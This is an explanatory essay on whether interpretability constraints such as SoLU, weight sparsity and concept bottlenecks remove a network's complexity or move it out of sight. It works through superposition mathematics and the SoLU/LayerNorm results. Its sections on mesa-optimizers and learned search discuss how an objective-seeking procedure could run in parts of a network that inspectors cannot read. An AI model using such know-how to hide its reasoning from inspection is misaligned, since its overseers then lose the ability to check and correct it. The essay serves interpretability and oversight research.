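# Do interpretability constraints remove a neural network's complexity or move it out of sight?

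## Features, neurons and the attempt to build readable networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Most of this work studies networks that are already trained. In a smaller line of work, researchers restrict the architecture or the training to make the network easier to read. An interpretability constraint is a restriction of this kind, such as forcing most of the connections to zero or allowing only a few units to respond to each input.

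Some networks with interpretability constraints perform about as well as ordinary ones. This could be because the constraint removed only needless complexity, or because the complex computation moved to a part of the network that the constraint doesn't cover. The difference matters to people who hope to inspect AI systems for dangerous internal procedures, because a readable layer is little help if the procedure runs in a neighboring one.

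### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, which supplies a vector: a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. That vector starts a running sum, the residual stream, one for each position in the text. Every layer computes something from the current sum and adds its result. If h is the sum when a block of layers begins, the block performs two steps:

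h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last block, a second table, the unembedding, turns the sum into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because all layers communicate through it and it does no processing itself. Even a transformer with no layers can make crude predictions, since the embedding and unembedding together can record that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

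The attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each moving information from one position to another. Each head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for that position and each earlier one. It scores how well each key matches the query, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head also computes a value vector for each of these positions, averages the values using those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. In "The capital of France is", a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "France", moving the country's name to the position where the model predicts the next word.

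The MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. W₁ turns the vector h into a longer list, typically four times as long. The activation function σ acts on each number in that list by itself; a common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W₂ turns the list back into a vector of the original length. Each number in the long middle list is a neuron.

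The residual stream therefore has to carry the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the preceding MLP layers contain about a hundred neurons for every dimension of the stream.

LayerNorm, a component in front of each layer, centres a vector of activations and rescales it to a standard size. Dividing every number in the vector by ten therefore leaves its output unchanged. Analyses commonly leave LayerNorm out of their equations because, for any one input, it does little more than rescale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also omits it and explains why. The omission is usually harmless, but it means that analyses often don't account for a component that can make small activations large again.

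Training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39.

### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as "this text is French". Definitions differ slightly. Barez and colleagues require that a feature correspond to a concept and that changing the feature change the related behaviour, so the mere presence of information is not enough. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not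 people have names for them. I would keep this second definition in use as well, because a constraint could double the number of units with an obvious label and leave the unnamed features as hard to find as before.

Neurons are the natural place to look for features because the activation function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately. This makes it plausible that a feature will line up with one neuron, though nothing guarantees it. Individual coordinates in the residual stream have no such special status, because one could rotate all the axes and adjust the neighbouring matrices to compensate without changing the network's outputs.

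Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one feature. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists several candidates from earlier research, including neurons for sentiment, French and Base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They find polysemanticity especially severe in language models. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

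A polysemantic neuron makes its connections to other neurons hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues compare a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code means little to a reader who doesn't know what its variables stand for. If a positive weight connects neuron A, which responds only to French text, to neuron B, which responds only to accented letters, the weight has an obvious meaning. If each neuron responds to three unrelated things, the weight has nine possible readings, and a network has millions of weights or more.

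### Learned search

Safety researchers who ask for readable networks have internal optimization in mind. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, but the network it produces usually is not. Similarly, a person searched for a bottle cap design that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching.

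A trained network that does run such a search is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that the paper translates as "below". Its objective, the mesa-objective, is whatever training happened to produce, not something a programmer wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned the objective "reach a door" or "reach something red", and these lead to different behavior only when it meets a blue door. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the algorithm that the network runs, not a second agent inside it.

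Learned search is a procedure, acquired in training, that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and picks one. The term excludes search that engineers program by hand, such as the tree search that some chess systems combine with learned judgement. Unlike hand-written search, learned search has no known location, and it is not obvious that a given network contains any, though some tasks favour it more than others.

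Behaviour alone does not show whether a network is an optimizer. Two networks could give identical outputs on the same thousand mazes, one by storing a thousand routes and the other by searching. The first would fail on new mazes, but a third network with good rules of thumb might solve those too without searching. This is why Hubinger and colleagues treat being an optimizer as a property of internal structure. They also concede that, with the interpretability methods of 2019 and no precise general definition of "optimizer", it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one.

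The proposal is to make the network's structure visible. The argument is that if a network with a transparent architecture has learned to search, it must have units that represent the candidates, units that hold their scores, and connections that compare them, and an inspector can read all of these before anyone deploys the system. Daniel Filan argues for something close to this in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*. Developers would use transparency methods to check a system. They would use theoretical work, including work on mesa-optimization, to decide which problems to look for. A participant in the LessWrong discussion around *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop*, which concerns training a model on the output of interpretability tools, is more doubtful. The participant allows that understanding might one day be so complete that "problematic thoughts have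 nowhere to hide", but calls this a long shot.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that an inspector who can read the pieces will recognise the procedure they make up. This is far from guaranteed. Barez and colleagues stress that features, however they are obtained, are units of analysis and not complete explanations. The second is that the search takes place in the part of the network that the constraint made readable. Experiments on constrained networks bear mostly on this second assumption.

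### Reading a finished network, or building a readable one

The more common approach is to train the network normally and interpret it afterwards. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a wide auxiliary network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, each of which ideally corresponds to one feature. Researchers can apply it to any model whose activations they can record, including models not designed to be interpretable. But the reconstruction is approximate, and some of the features may play no causal role in the network.

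The alternative is to change the thing under study. Elhage and colleagues observe that researchers are in the odd position of being reverse engineers who also get to design the hardware. They hope that many architectures perform about equally well and differ greatly in how easy they are to decipher, in which case one might as well choose a legible one. The constraints that researchers have tried fall into a handful of families:

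- Special activation functions favour a signal concentrated on one neuron and suppress a signal spread thinly over many.
- Weight sparsity sets all but a small share of the connections to zero.
- Attention sparsity makes each head draw on only a few earlier tokens.
- Locality penalties give neurons positions in space and add a cost to the loss for long connections.
- Expert routing sends each input to a few out of many specialised subnetworks.
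- New basic operations replace the usual arithmetic with pieces that are easier to inspect, such as a learned curve on every connection that a researcher can plot.

These methods all restrict structure. An older family, the concept bottleneck model, restricts meaning instead. The designer writes a list of human concepts, and the network must make its prediction through them. Such models lose accuracy when the list leaves out something relevant. Later versions let the bottleneck carry additional high-dimensional information. According to Barez and colleagues, this recovers the accuracy but lets information that nobody can interpret leak through. Part of the prediction then no longer depends on the readable concepts.

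### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a researcher imposes a constraint and the constrained part becomes easier to read. At least four different things could have happened.

A constraint removes complexity if the whole network computes as well as before in a way that takes less to describe. For example, a small network might add two-digit numbers with hundreds of neurons, each covering a patch of memorised sums. Under the constraint, training might instead produce a network that reaches the same loss with the simpler schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying, and adding the tens.

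Relocation means that computation leaves the readable part of a network and continues elsewhere in it. For example, a network might use a tangle of neurons in its second MLP layer to close each quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Suppose a researcher allows only ten neurons in that layer to be active at once. The layer becomes readable and the loss doesn't change, but a group of attention heads in the third layer now tracks the quotation marks in an equally tangled way. Anyone who examined only the second layer would wrongly conclude that the constraint had removed the complexity.

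When a network becomes less capable, its loss rises. A network under the same restriction might stop distinguishing Spanish from Portuguese. Its remaining neurons would be easy to label, partly because they do less.

A constrained network may reach the old loss only by becoming wider or using more compute to train or run. For example, if one neuron responded to both French text and Base64, the designer can make the layer eight times as wide so that each feature gets its own neuron. No complexity has moved elsewhere and the network has lost no ability, but that layer now needs about eight times the arithmetic.

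| Outcome | Loss at the original size | Constrained part | Rest of the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | Unchanged | Simpler | No more complicated |
| Relocation | Unchanged | Simpler | More complicated |
| Lost capability | Higher | Simpler | About the same |
| Added cost | Higher, until the network grows | Easier to read, but larger | About the same |

The constrained part of the network looks better in every case, so telling the outcomes apart requires examining the whole network at a fixed loss. This means training an ordinary network and a constrained one on the same data and, if the constrained one does worse, enlarging it until the losses match. The enlargement shows how much extra size the constraint requires, and if no practical enlargement closes the gap, capability is lost. Comparing complexity makes sense only once the losses match, and the comparison has to include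 the attention heads, the residual stream and LayerNorm as well as the neurons that the constraint was meant to make readable.

Two networks can have the same average loss even if one is worse at Portuguese and better at brackets, so it helps to compare them task by task. It also helps to disable the readable part and measure how much the loss rises. If it barely rises, the readable part contributed little to the network's performance. Comparing the networks' complexity is harder than comparing their performance, because there is no agreed measure of how complicated a whole network is, and a real constraint can remove some complexity while moving some out of sight.

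## Superposition: why a network stores more features than it has neurons

Many interpretability constraints are meant to prevent superposition or make it easier to undo. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions only if some of their directions overlap, and training produces this overlap because it lowers the loss. A constraint that prevents the overlap therefore raises the loss, by an amount that depends on how rare and how important the features are.

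Language has an enormous number of rare features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives its own authors as an example. Language models store information about several of them, though they presumably come up in well under one token in a million. A neuron reserved for one of them would be inactive almost all the time.

### The toy model

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, so Elhage and colleagues made artificial data whose features they knew in advance. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is present with probability p, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. Features with a small p are sparse. Each feature also has an importance, a weight that sets how much an error on that feature adds to the loss.

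The model squeezes the n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average, over many inputs, of

I₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + I₂(x₂ − x₂′)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − xₙ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction along which the model stores feature i. The model reads the feature back by taking the dot product of h with Wᵢ. Suppose only feature j is present, with value 1. The reading for feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, is then Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which is zero if the two directions are perpendicular. If they overlap, feature j causes an error in the reading of feature i, called interference.

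Without the ReLU, the model does best by keeping the m most important features and ignoring the rest, because an extra feature always costs more in interference than it gains. The ReLU changes this. When exactly one feature is present, at full strength, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the model stores more features at full length. The second sum is the interference, and the ReLU sets each of its terms to zero wherever Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ is negative. Two features can point in opposite directions without interfering, as long as they never occur together. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps, though it shrinks the correct outputs too. As features become rarer, inputs that contain two of them become rarer still, so this formula accounts for more of the loss.

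A model trained to represent five features in two dimensions stores more of them when each is present less often. If every feature is always present, the model gives perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and drops the other three. If each feature is present 20% of the time, the model stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

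### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, in which two features must share a single dimension, can be worked out by hand. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and is uniform on [0, 1] when present. The first has importance 1 and the second importance r, where r is at most 1.

One option is to store them in opposite directions, W = (1, −1), with no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the model rebuilds the features as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is present, with value 0.8, h is 0.8 and both readings are exact. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5, the readings are 0.5 and 0, and each is off by 0.3. In general, when both features are present, each error equals the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, and both features are present with probability p², so the loss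 is

p²(1 + r)/6

The other option is to give the dimension to the first feature, W = (1, 0), and always output the second feature's average value, p/2. The first feature comes back perfectly. The second contributes its variance times its importance:

r(p/3 − p²/4)

Sharing has the lower loss when p is below 4r/(2 + 5r), which is 0.57 when the two features matter equally (r = 1) and 0.16 when the second matters a tenth as much (r = 0.1).

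| Probability p | Shared, r = 1 | Dedicated, r = 1 | Shared, r = 0.1 | Dedicated, r = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.183 | 0.0083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.046 | 0.0104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 | 0.0018 | 0.0031 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |

The advantage of sharing grows quickly as p falls, because the loss from sharing is proportional to p² while the loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to p. At p = 0.01, if the features are equally important, dropping a feature adds about a hundred times as much loss as sharing.

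The calculation fixes the shared solution's weights at 1 and −1 and its bias at zero. Training could adjust all three, which might lower the loss. The dedicated solution can't be improved, because it already represents the first feature exactly and guesses the mean for the second, which is the best constant guess. The true threshold is therefore at least 4r/(2 + 5r).

### Ignored, dedicated or shared

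Elhage and colleagues trained this two-feature model over a grid, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. When the second feature is common, the model leaves it out if it is less important than the first and represents it instead of the first if it is more important. When both features are rare, the model represents both in the same dimension.

The boundaries between these regions are sharp. Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly with p, but the arrangement with the lowest loss switches abruptly where two curves cross, as they do at p = 0.57 in the hand calculation. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the version without a bias exactly and found that the best weights can also move smoothly within a region. He also found a fourth solution when both features are common and important,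 in which both weights are about 0.71 and the model cannot distinguish the two features.

In larger models, superposition starts with the less important features and reaches the most important ones only as p falls. If the same holds in language models, common and important features would be the easiest to find, and the many rare ones would share the remaining space. The features a learned search used on most inputs would then be more likely to get their own dimensions than those it used rarely.

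Which features share neurons also depends on which ones occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made features appear in sets, the model tended to store the members of a set in perpendicular directions. When they made features exclude each other, the model tended to store them in opposite directions. This may partly explain why the features of one polysemantic neuron can look so unrelated. Features from very different kinds of text rarely occur together, so they interfere with each other very little. If two features always occur together and there isn't room for both, the model sometimes stores their sum and loses the difference between them.

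### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure what each feature receives as a fraction of a dimension. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and an ignored feature has a capacity of 0. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. The pentagon's five capacities add up to 2, which uses both of its dimensions.

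Training then resembles dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. Each increment goes wherever it reduces the loss most, until all the features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that level at a capacity of 1, and gets nothing if even its first increment would provide less benefit than that. Features share dimensions only if returns diminish. If each increment reduced the loss more than the last, the best allocation would give each feature either a whole dimension or nothing.

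Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with fewer squaring neurons than there are terms. For independent features with mean zero and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value, which is large for a feature that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The first sum measures how badly the network represents the true terms. The second measures interference, the products xᵢxⱼ that don't belong in the answer. Sparser features have a higher k, which gives the first sum more weight relative to the second.

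The threshold is k = 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. At or below it, every feature gets a whole dimension or none. Above it, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ depends on how many dimensions are available. If features are absent half the time and normally distributed otherwise, their kurtosis is 6, so they share when their importance is between 40% and 100% of λ. If they are absent 95% of the time, their kurtosis is 60 and the range begins at about 3% of λ. The exact threshold applies only to this quadratic network, though sparsity also widens the range for sharing in the ReLU model.

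### Overlapping directions and rotated ones

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes would separate them completely. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the features' directions, not by neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy.

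Polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which random initial weights placed several features on one neuron, and a training pressure towards sparse activations then kept them there.

Interpretability constraints affect these two cases differently. When features are only rotated or badly placed, a constraint that aligns them with neurons could make the layer more readable without discarding anything. But when there are more features than neurons, no alignment can give each feature its own neuron, so the surplus features must be represented some other way or lost.

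How well overlapping features can be recovered also depends on the method. Shi and colleagues analyze the pair stored in opposite directions, with each feature either on or off. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare, but the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, a linear predictor trained on a layer's activations. A weak result from such a probe therefore doesn't show that the feature is absent.

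### How many directions fit

A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 1/√m in size, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. The chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most about 2e^(−mε²/2). N random directions form about N²/2 pairs, so no pair is likely to exceed ε as long as N stays below roughly e^(mε²/4). With 10,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, that is e²⁵, or about 70 billion directions.

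A layer can use fewer features than this, because interference adds up when many features are present at once. If 100 features are present in those 10,000 dimensions, in random directions and at full strength, the combined interference on any other feature is typically about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. Some combinations cancel completely. For example, three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally strong produces the same h as an input with none.

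If each feature is present with a fixed probability p, adding features raises the average number present at once. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, m. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is 1/(p ln(1/p)) features per dimension, which is about 22 when p is 0.01 and about 145 when p is 0.001.

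### Computing new features in superposition

An MLP layer computes new features as well as storing them. For example, it can compute "this is a French text and the last word was a verb" from its two parts. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to do this with shared neurons. They trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Each feature needs two ReLU neurons for this, one for positive values and one for negative, so dedicated neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were present 30% of the time or more, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 3%, a few highly polysemantic neurons handled the less important features, and at 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

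In between, many neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron would nearly all come from its main feature, so someone who looked only at those would wrongly call it monosemantic. Anyone who judges an architecture such as SoLU, which favours single strong neurons, by its neurons' strongest activations could make the same mistake.

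*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) limits this sharing by deriving a lower bound on the information a network's parameters must hold. It considers networks that compute new features, each of which is the AND of two input features, meaning that it is present exactly when both inputs are. One architecture should be able to compute any list of such ANDs, depending on its parameters, so each list needs its own parameter setting. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 possible pairs, and specifying an ordered list of 1,000 of them takes about 18,900 bits. The parameters must hold at least that much information.

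Computing F new features generally takes on the order of F log F bits of parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of square weight matrices, it needs at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons. This means m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features, although the number they can store grows exponentially with m. The bound on computation also holds for networks that are wrong on a limited share of inputs.

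Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the bound, with about √F log F neurons. In the simplest case, each AND gets a random group of neurons, and both of its inputs feed every neuron in the group. With a bias of −1, each neuron outputs 1 when both inputs are present and 0 when only one is. The next step averages the group's outputs, which dilutes the noise from other ANDs with overlapping groups, and a threshold removes the rest. Inputs that appear in many ANDs need a different arrangement. The construction assumes that at most two input features are present at once, and its size grows exponentially with that limit.

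These results imply that the number of parameters is a better guide to how many features a network can compute than the number of neurons. They also imply that a network that loses most of its weights loses some of the functions it could have computed. This limit on compression applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family. Shi and colleagues point out that one particular function may have a much smaller implementation, so the limit doesn't directly show that a given trained network is too complicated to simplify.

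*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that computes the AND of every pair of n input features at once. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two of its inputs are present. Averaging the neurons that read both A and B shows whether both features are present. If they are, all of those neurons respond. If A is present with an unrelated feature C instead, only the few that also read C respond, and the average stays near zero.

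Computing the AND of every pair of n features takes about √n/ε² neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error. This assumes a fixed limit on how many features are present at once and inputs that are themselves in superposition. The result is compatible with the Adler–Shavit bound, which would seem to require at least n neurons for the roughly n²/2 pairs. The all-pairs network always does the same job, so its parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. The selection happens later, in whatever reads the neurons. The formulas describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features, even in the easier case where each input has its own coordinate.

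Hänni and colleagues also prove that linear readouts can extract all the pairwise ANDs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A probe that finds "A and B" in a layer's activations may therefore have found something that was there before training and that no later part of the network uses. To show that the network uses the feature, a researcher has to intervene on it and see whether the output changes.

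The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but whether training finds them is a separate, contested question. Shi and colleagues recount a series of experiments on it. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features and got a lower loss than a network that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the setup had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixture and compared two losses. With squared error, the network still computed half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and computed all of them, though with somewhat weakened outputs.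 So the form of the loss can determine whether computation in superposition appears, and language models are trained with a different loss from either of these.

### How well the toy picture fits language models

Several patterns in real networks match the toy model's predictions. Clean and polysemantic neurons occur in the same layer. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, as expected if later layers detect rarer things. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this layer may distinguish the uses of one token, such as "die" in English and in German, and that such specific features would be very sparse. They expect superposition to carry over to real models but are much less sure about the pentagons and other geometric shapes.

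The most quantitative evidence concerns scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss falls as the model grows. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, argue that superposition accounts for part of this fall. If a layer of width m stores many features in roughly random directions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, and the loss due to interference should fall in proportion. Their toy model behaves this way when it stores most features in superposition. When they fitted the same relationship to open-weight language models, loss was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with a predicted power of 1.

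That is a close match for such a simple theory. But the comparison treats each token as one feature and looks only at overlaps in the unembedding, not at the MLP neurons or the features in the middle of the network. Shi and colleagues also note that matching exponents don't identify the mechanism, and a stronger test would change the interference and check whether the loss responds as predicted. The basic assumption that each feature has one direction is also uncertain, since some quantities in language models vary along curves.

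### The price of removing superposition

Elhage and colleagues easily remove superposition from the toy model by adding a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. The penalty in effect eliminates features below a certain importance, so the model performs worse on its task. A network without superposition would probably need several times as many neurons to match one with it.

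Elhage and colleagues argue that this penalty may depend on the hardware and the architecture. Each added neuron requires more computation because an ordinary network does arithmetic for every neuron on every input, including those that output zero. If a network could skip the inactive ones, splitting a polysemantic neuron into several monosemantic ones would add little computation, and superposition might no longer be worthwhile. Expert routing is a partial step in this direction.

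The toy model can't show relocation because it has only one hidden layer, so a feature removed from that layer can't be stored elsewhere. In a transformer, the feature could move to another layer, an attention head or the residual stream. The residual stream can hold features in superposition without using neurons, so a penalty on the neurons of one MLP layer affects that stream only indirectly.

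## Activation functions that favour single neurons, and the features they hide

Anthropic researchers designed the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function, to align features with single neurons. It may be an early example in transformers of a constraint that moves complexity out of sight. When Elhage and colleagues trained language models with SoLU, people could quickly label more of the neurons. But the models performed as well as ordinary ones only after the researchers added a second component, which can restore the features that SoLU suppresses.

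### How SoLU works

Ordinary activation functions act on each neuron separately. GeLU, a common choice in language models, is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that neuron's own input. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons, and the multiplication is element by element. Softmax values add up to one, so a larger input to one neuron lowers the softmax values of the others.

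Suppose a layer has four neurons and its input is (4, 0, 0, 0). The exponentials are 54.6, 1, 1 and 1, so the first neuron's softmax value is 54.6/57.6, or 0.95. Multiplying that by its input of 4 gives an output of 3.8. If the input is (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron has a softmax value of 0.25 and outputs 0.25. If the input is (4, 1, 4, 1), the two strong neurons each have a softmax value of about 0.48 and output about 1.9, while the two weak neurons output about 0.02 each.

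SoLU lets a feature stored on one neuron pass through almost intact but shrinks a feature stored as a weak pattern across many neurons. It also discourages two features from sharing a neuron, because its output grows faster than its input. When both features are present, the neuron's response is larger than the sum of its responses to each alone, so the next layer can't easily separate them.

With SoLU alone, the neurons looked much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The larger models lost more performance. This is what the superposition hypothesis predicts.

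### What LayerNorm restores

Elhage and colleagues then added an extra LayerNorm directly after SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and performance recovered. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model did as well as an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The two models' losses usually differed by at most about 0.01, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. Results on seven other language tests were also similar overall, though the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

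Because LayerNorm divides a vector by its standard deviation, the vector's overall scale has no effect on the result. The softmax in SoLU divides every neuron's output by the same sum of exponentials, and LayerNorm cancels that division:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σ exp(xᵢ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

A network trained with x · exp(x) in place of SoLU would compute the same function. The softmax denominator changes only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the researchers interpreted. Later layers receive the activations after the LayerNorm.

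Three inputs to the four-neuron layer show the effect. The last column leaves out LayerNorm's learned scale and offset.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

The second input stands for a feature spread over two neurons. After SoLU its vector is about a seventh as long as the single-neuron feature's, but after LayerNorm both vectors have length 2. In the third row, both features are present and the strong neuron sets the scale, so the spread feature almost disappears. (A perfectly even input such as (1, 1, 1, 1) is an exception, because subtracting the average leaves only zeros.)

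Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a SoLU layer holds two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present. The others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm then scales them back up.

### The neuron study

Three of the researchers judged 660 randomly chosen neurons without knowing which model each came from. At each of five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, 60 neurons came from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one. The other 60 came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU.

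For each neuron, the evaluator looked at about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it, with the tokens shaded by activation strength. After one or two minutes, the evaluator marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the evaluators marked about 35% of ordinary neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, they marked 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of the difference is about nine points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 25-point gap that held up to 40 layers, but it could explain the whole gap at 64. Another possible explanation, from Elhage and colleagues, is that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

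The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so some of the improvement may come from LayerNorm. A single sample of 60 neurons isn't enough to tell how much.

One evaluator found a much larger effect than the other two, judging about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable where the others judged about 40%. All three judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. After the unblinding, the team thought this evaluator had a higher standard and was less willing to ignore weak responses. That would also fit with SoLU having shrunk the weak responses until they hardly showed in the shading, so that a stricter standard would lower the count for ordinary neurons but barely change it for SoLU neurons.

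The study has a more basic limitation, which the toy model exposed. The snippets showed only strong responses, so a neuron that also responds weakly to ten other features would still seem interpretable. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that neurons with clean strong responses would usually have clean weak ones too. In a note added after publication, they write that further experiments made them more pessimistic, at least when the design optimises for clean strong responses. SoLU is such a design, so the study supports the claim that its strong activations are easier to label, but provides little evidence about the weaker ones.

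### What the weak activations contain

To look for hidden features, the researchers collected text examples at many levels of activation, both before and after the extra LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, they had a strong impression that the activations after LayerNorm included many more examples that didn't fit the label, mostly among the weak activations.

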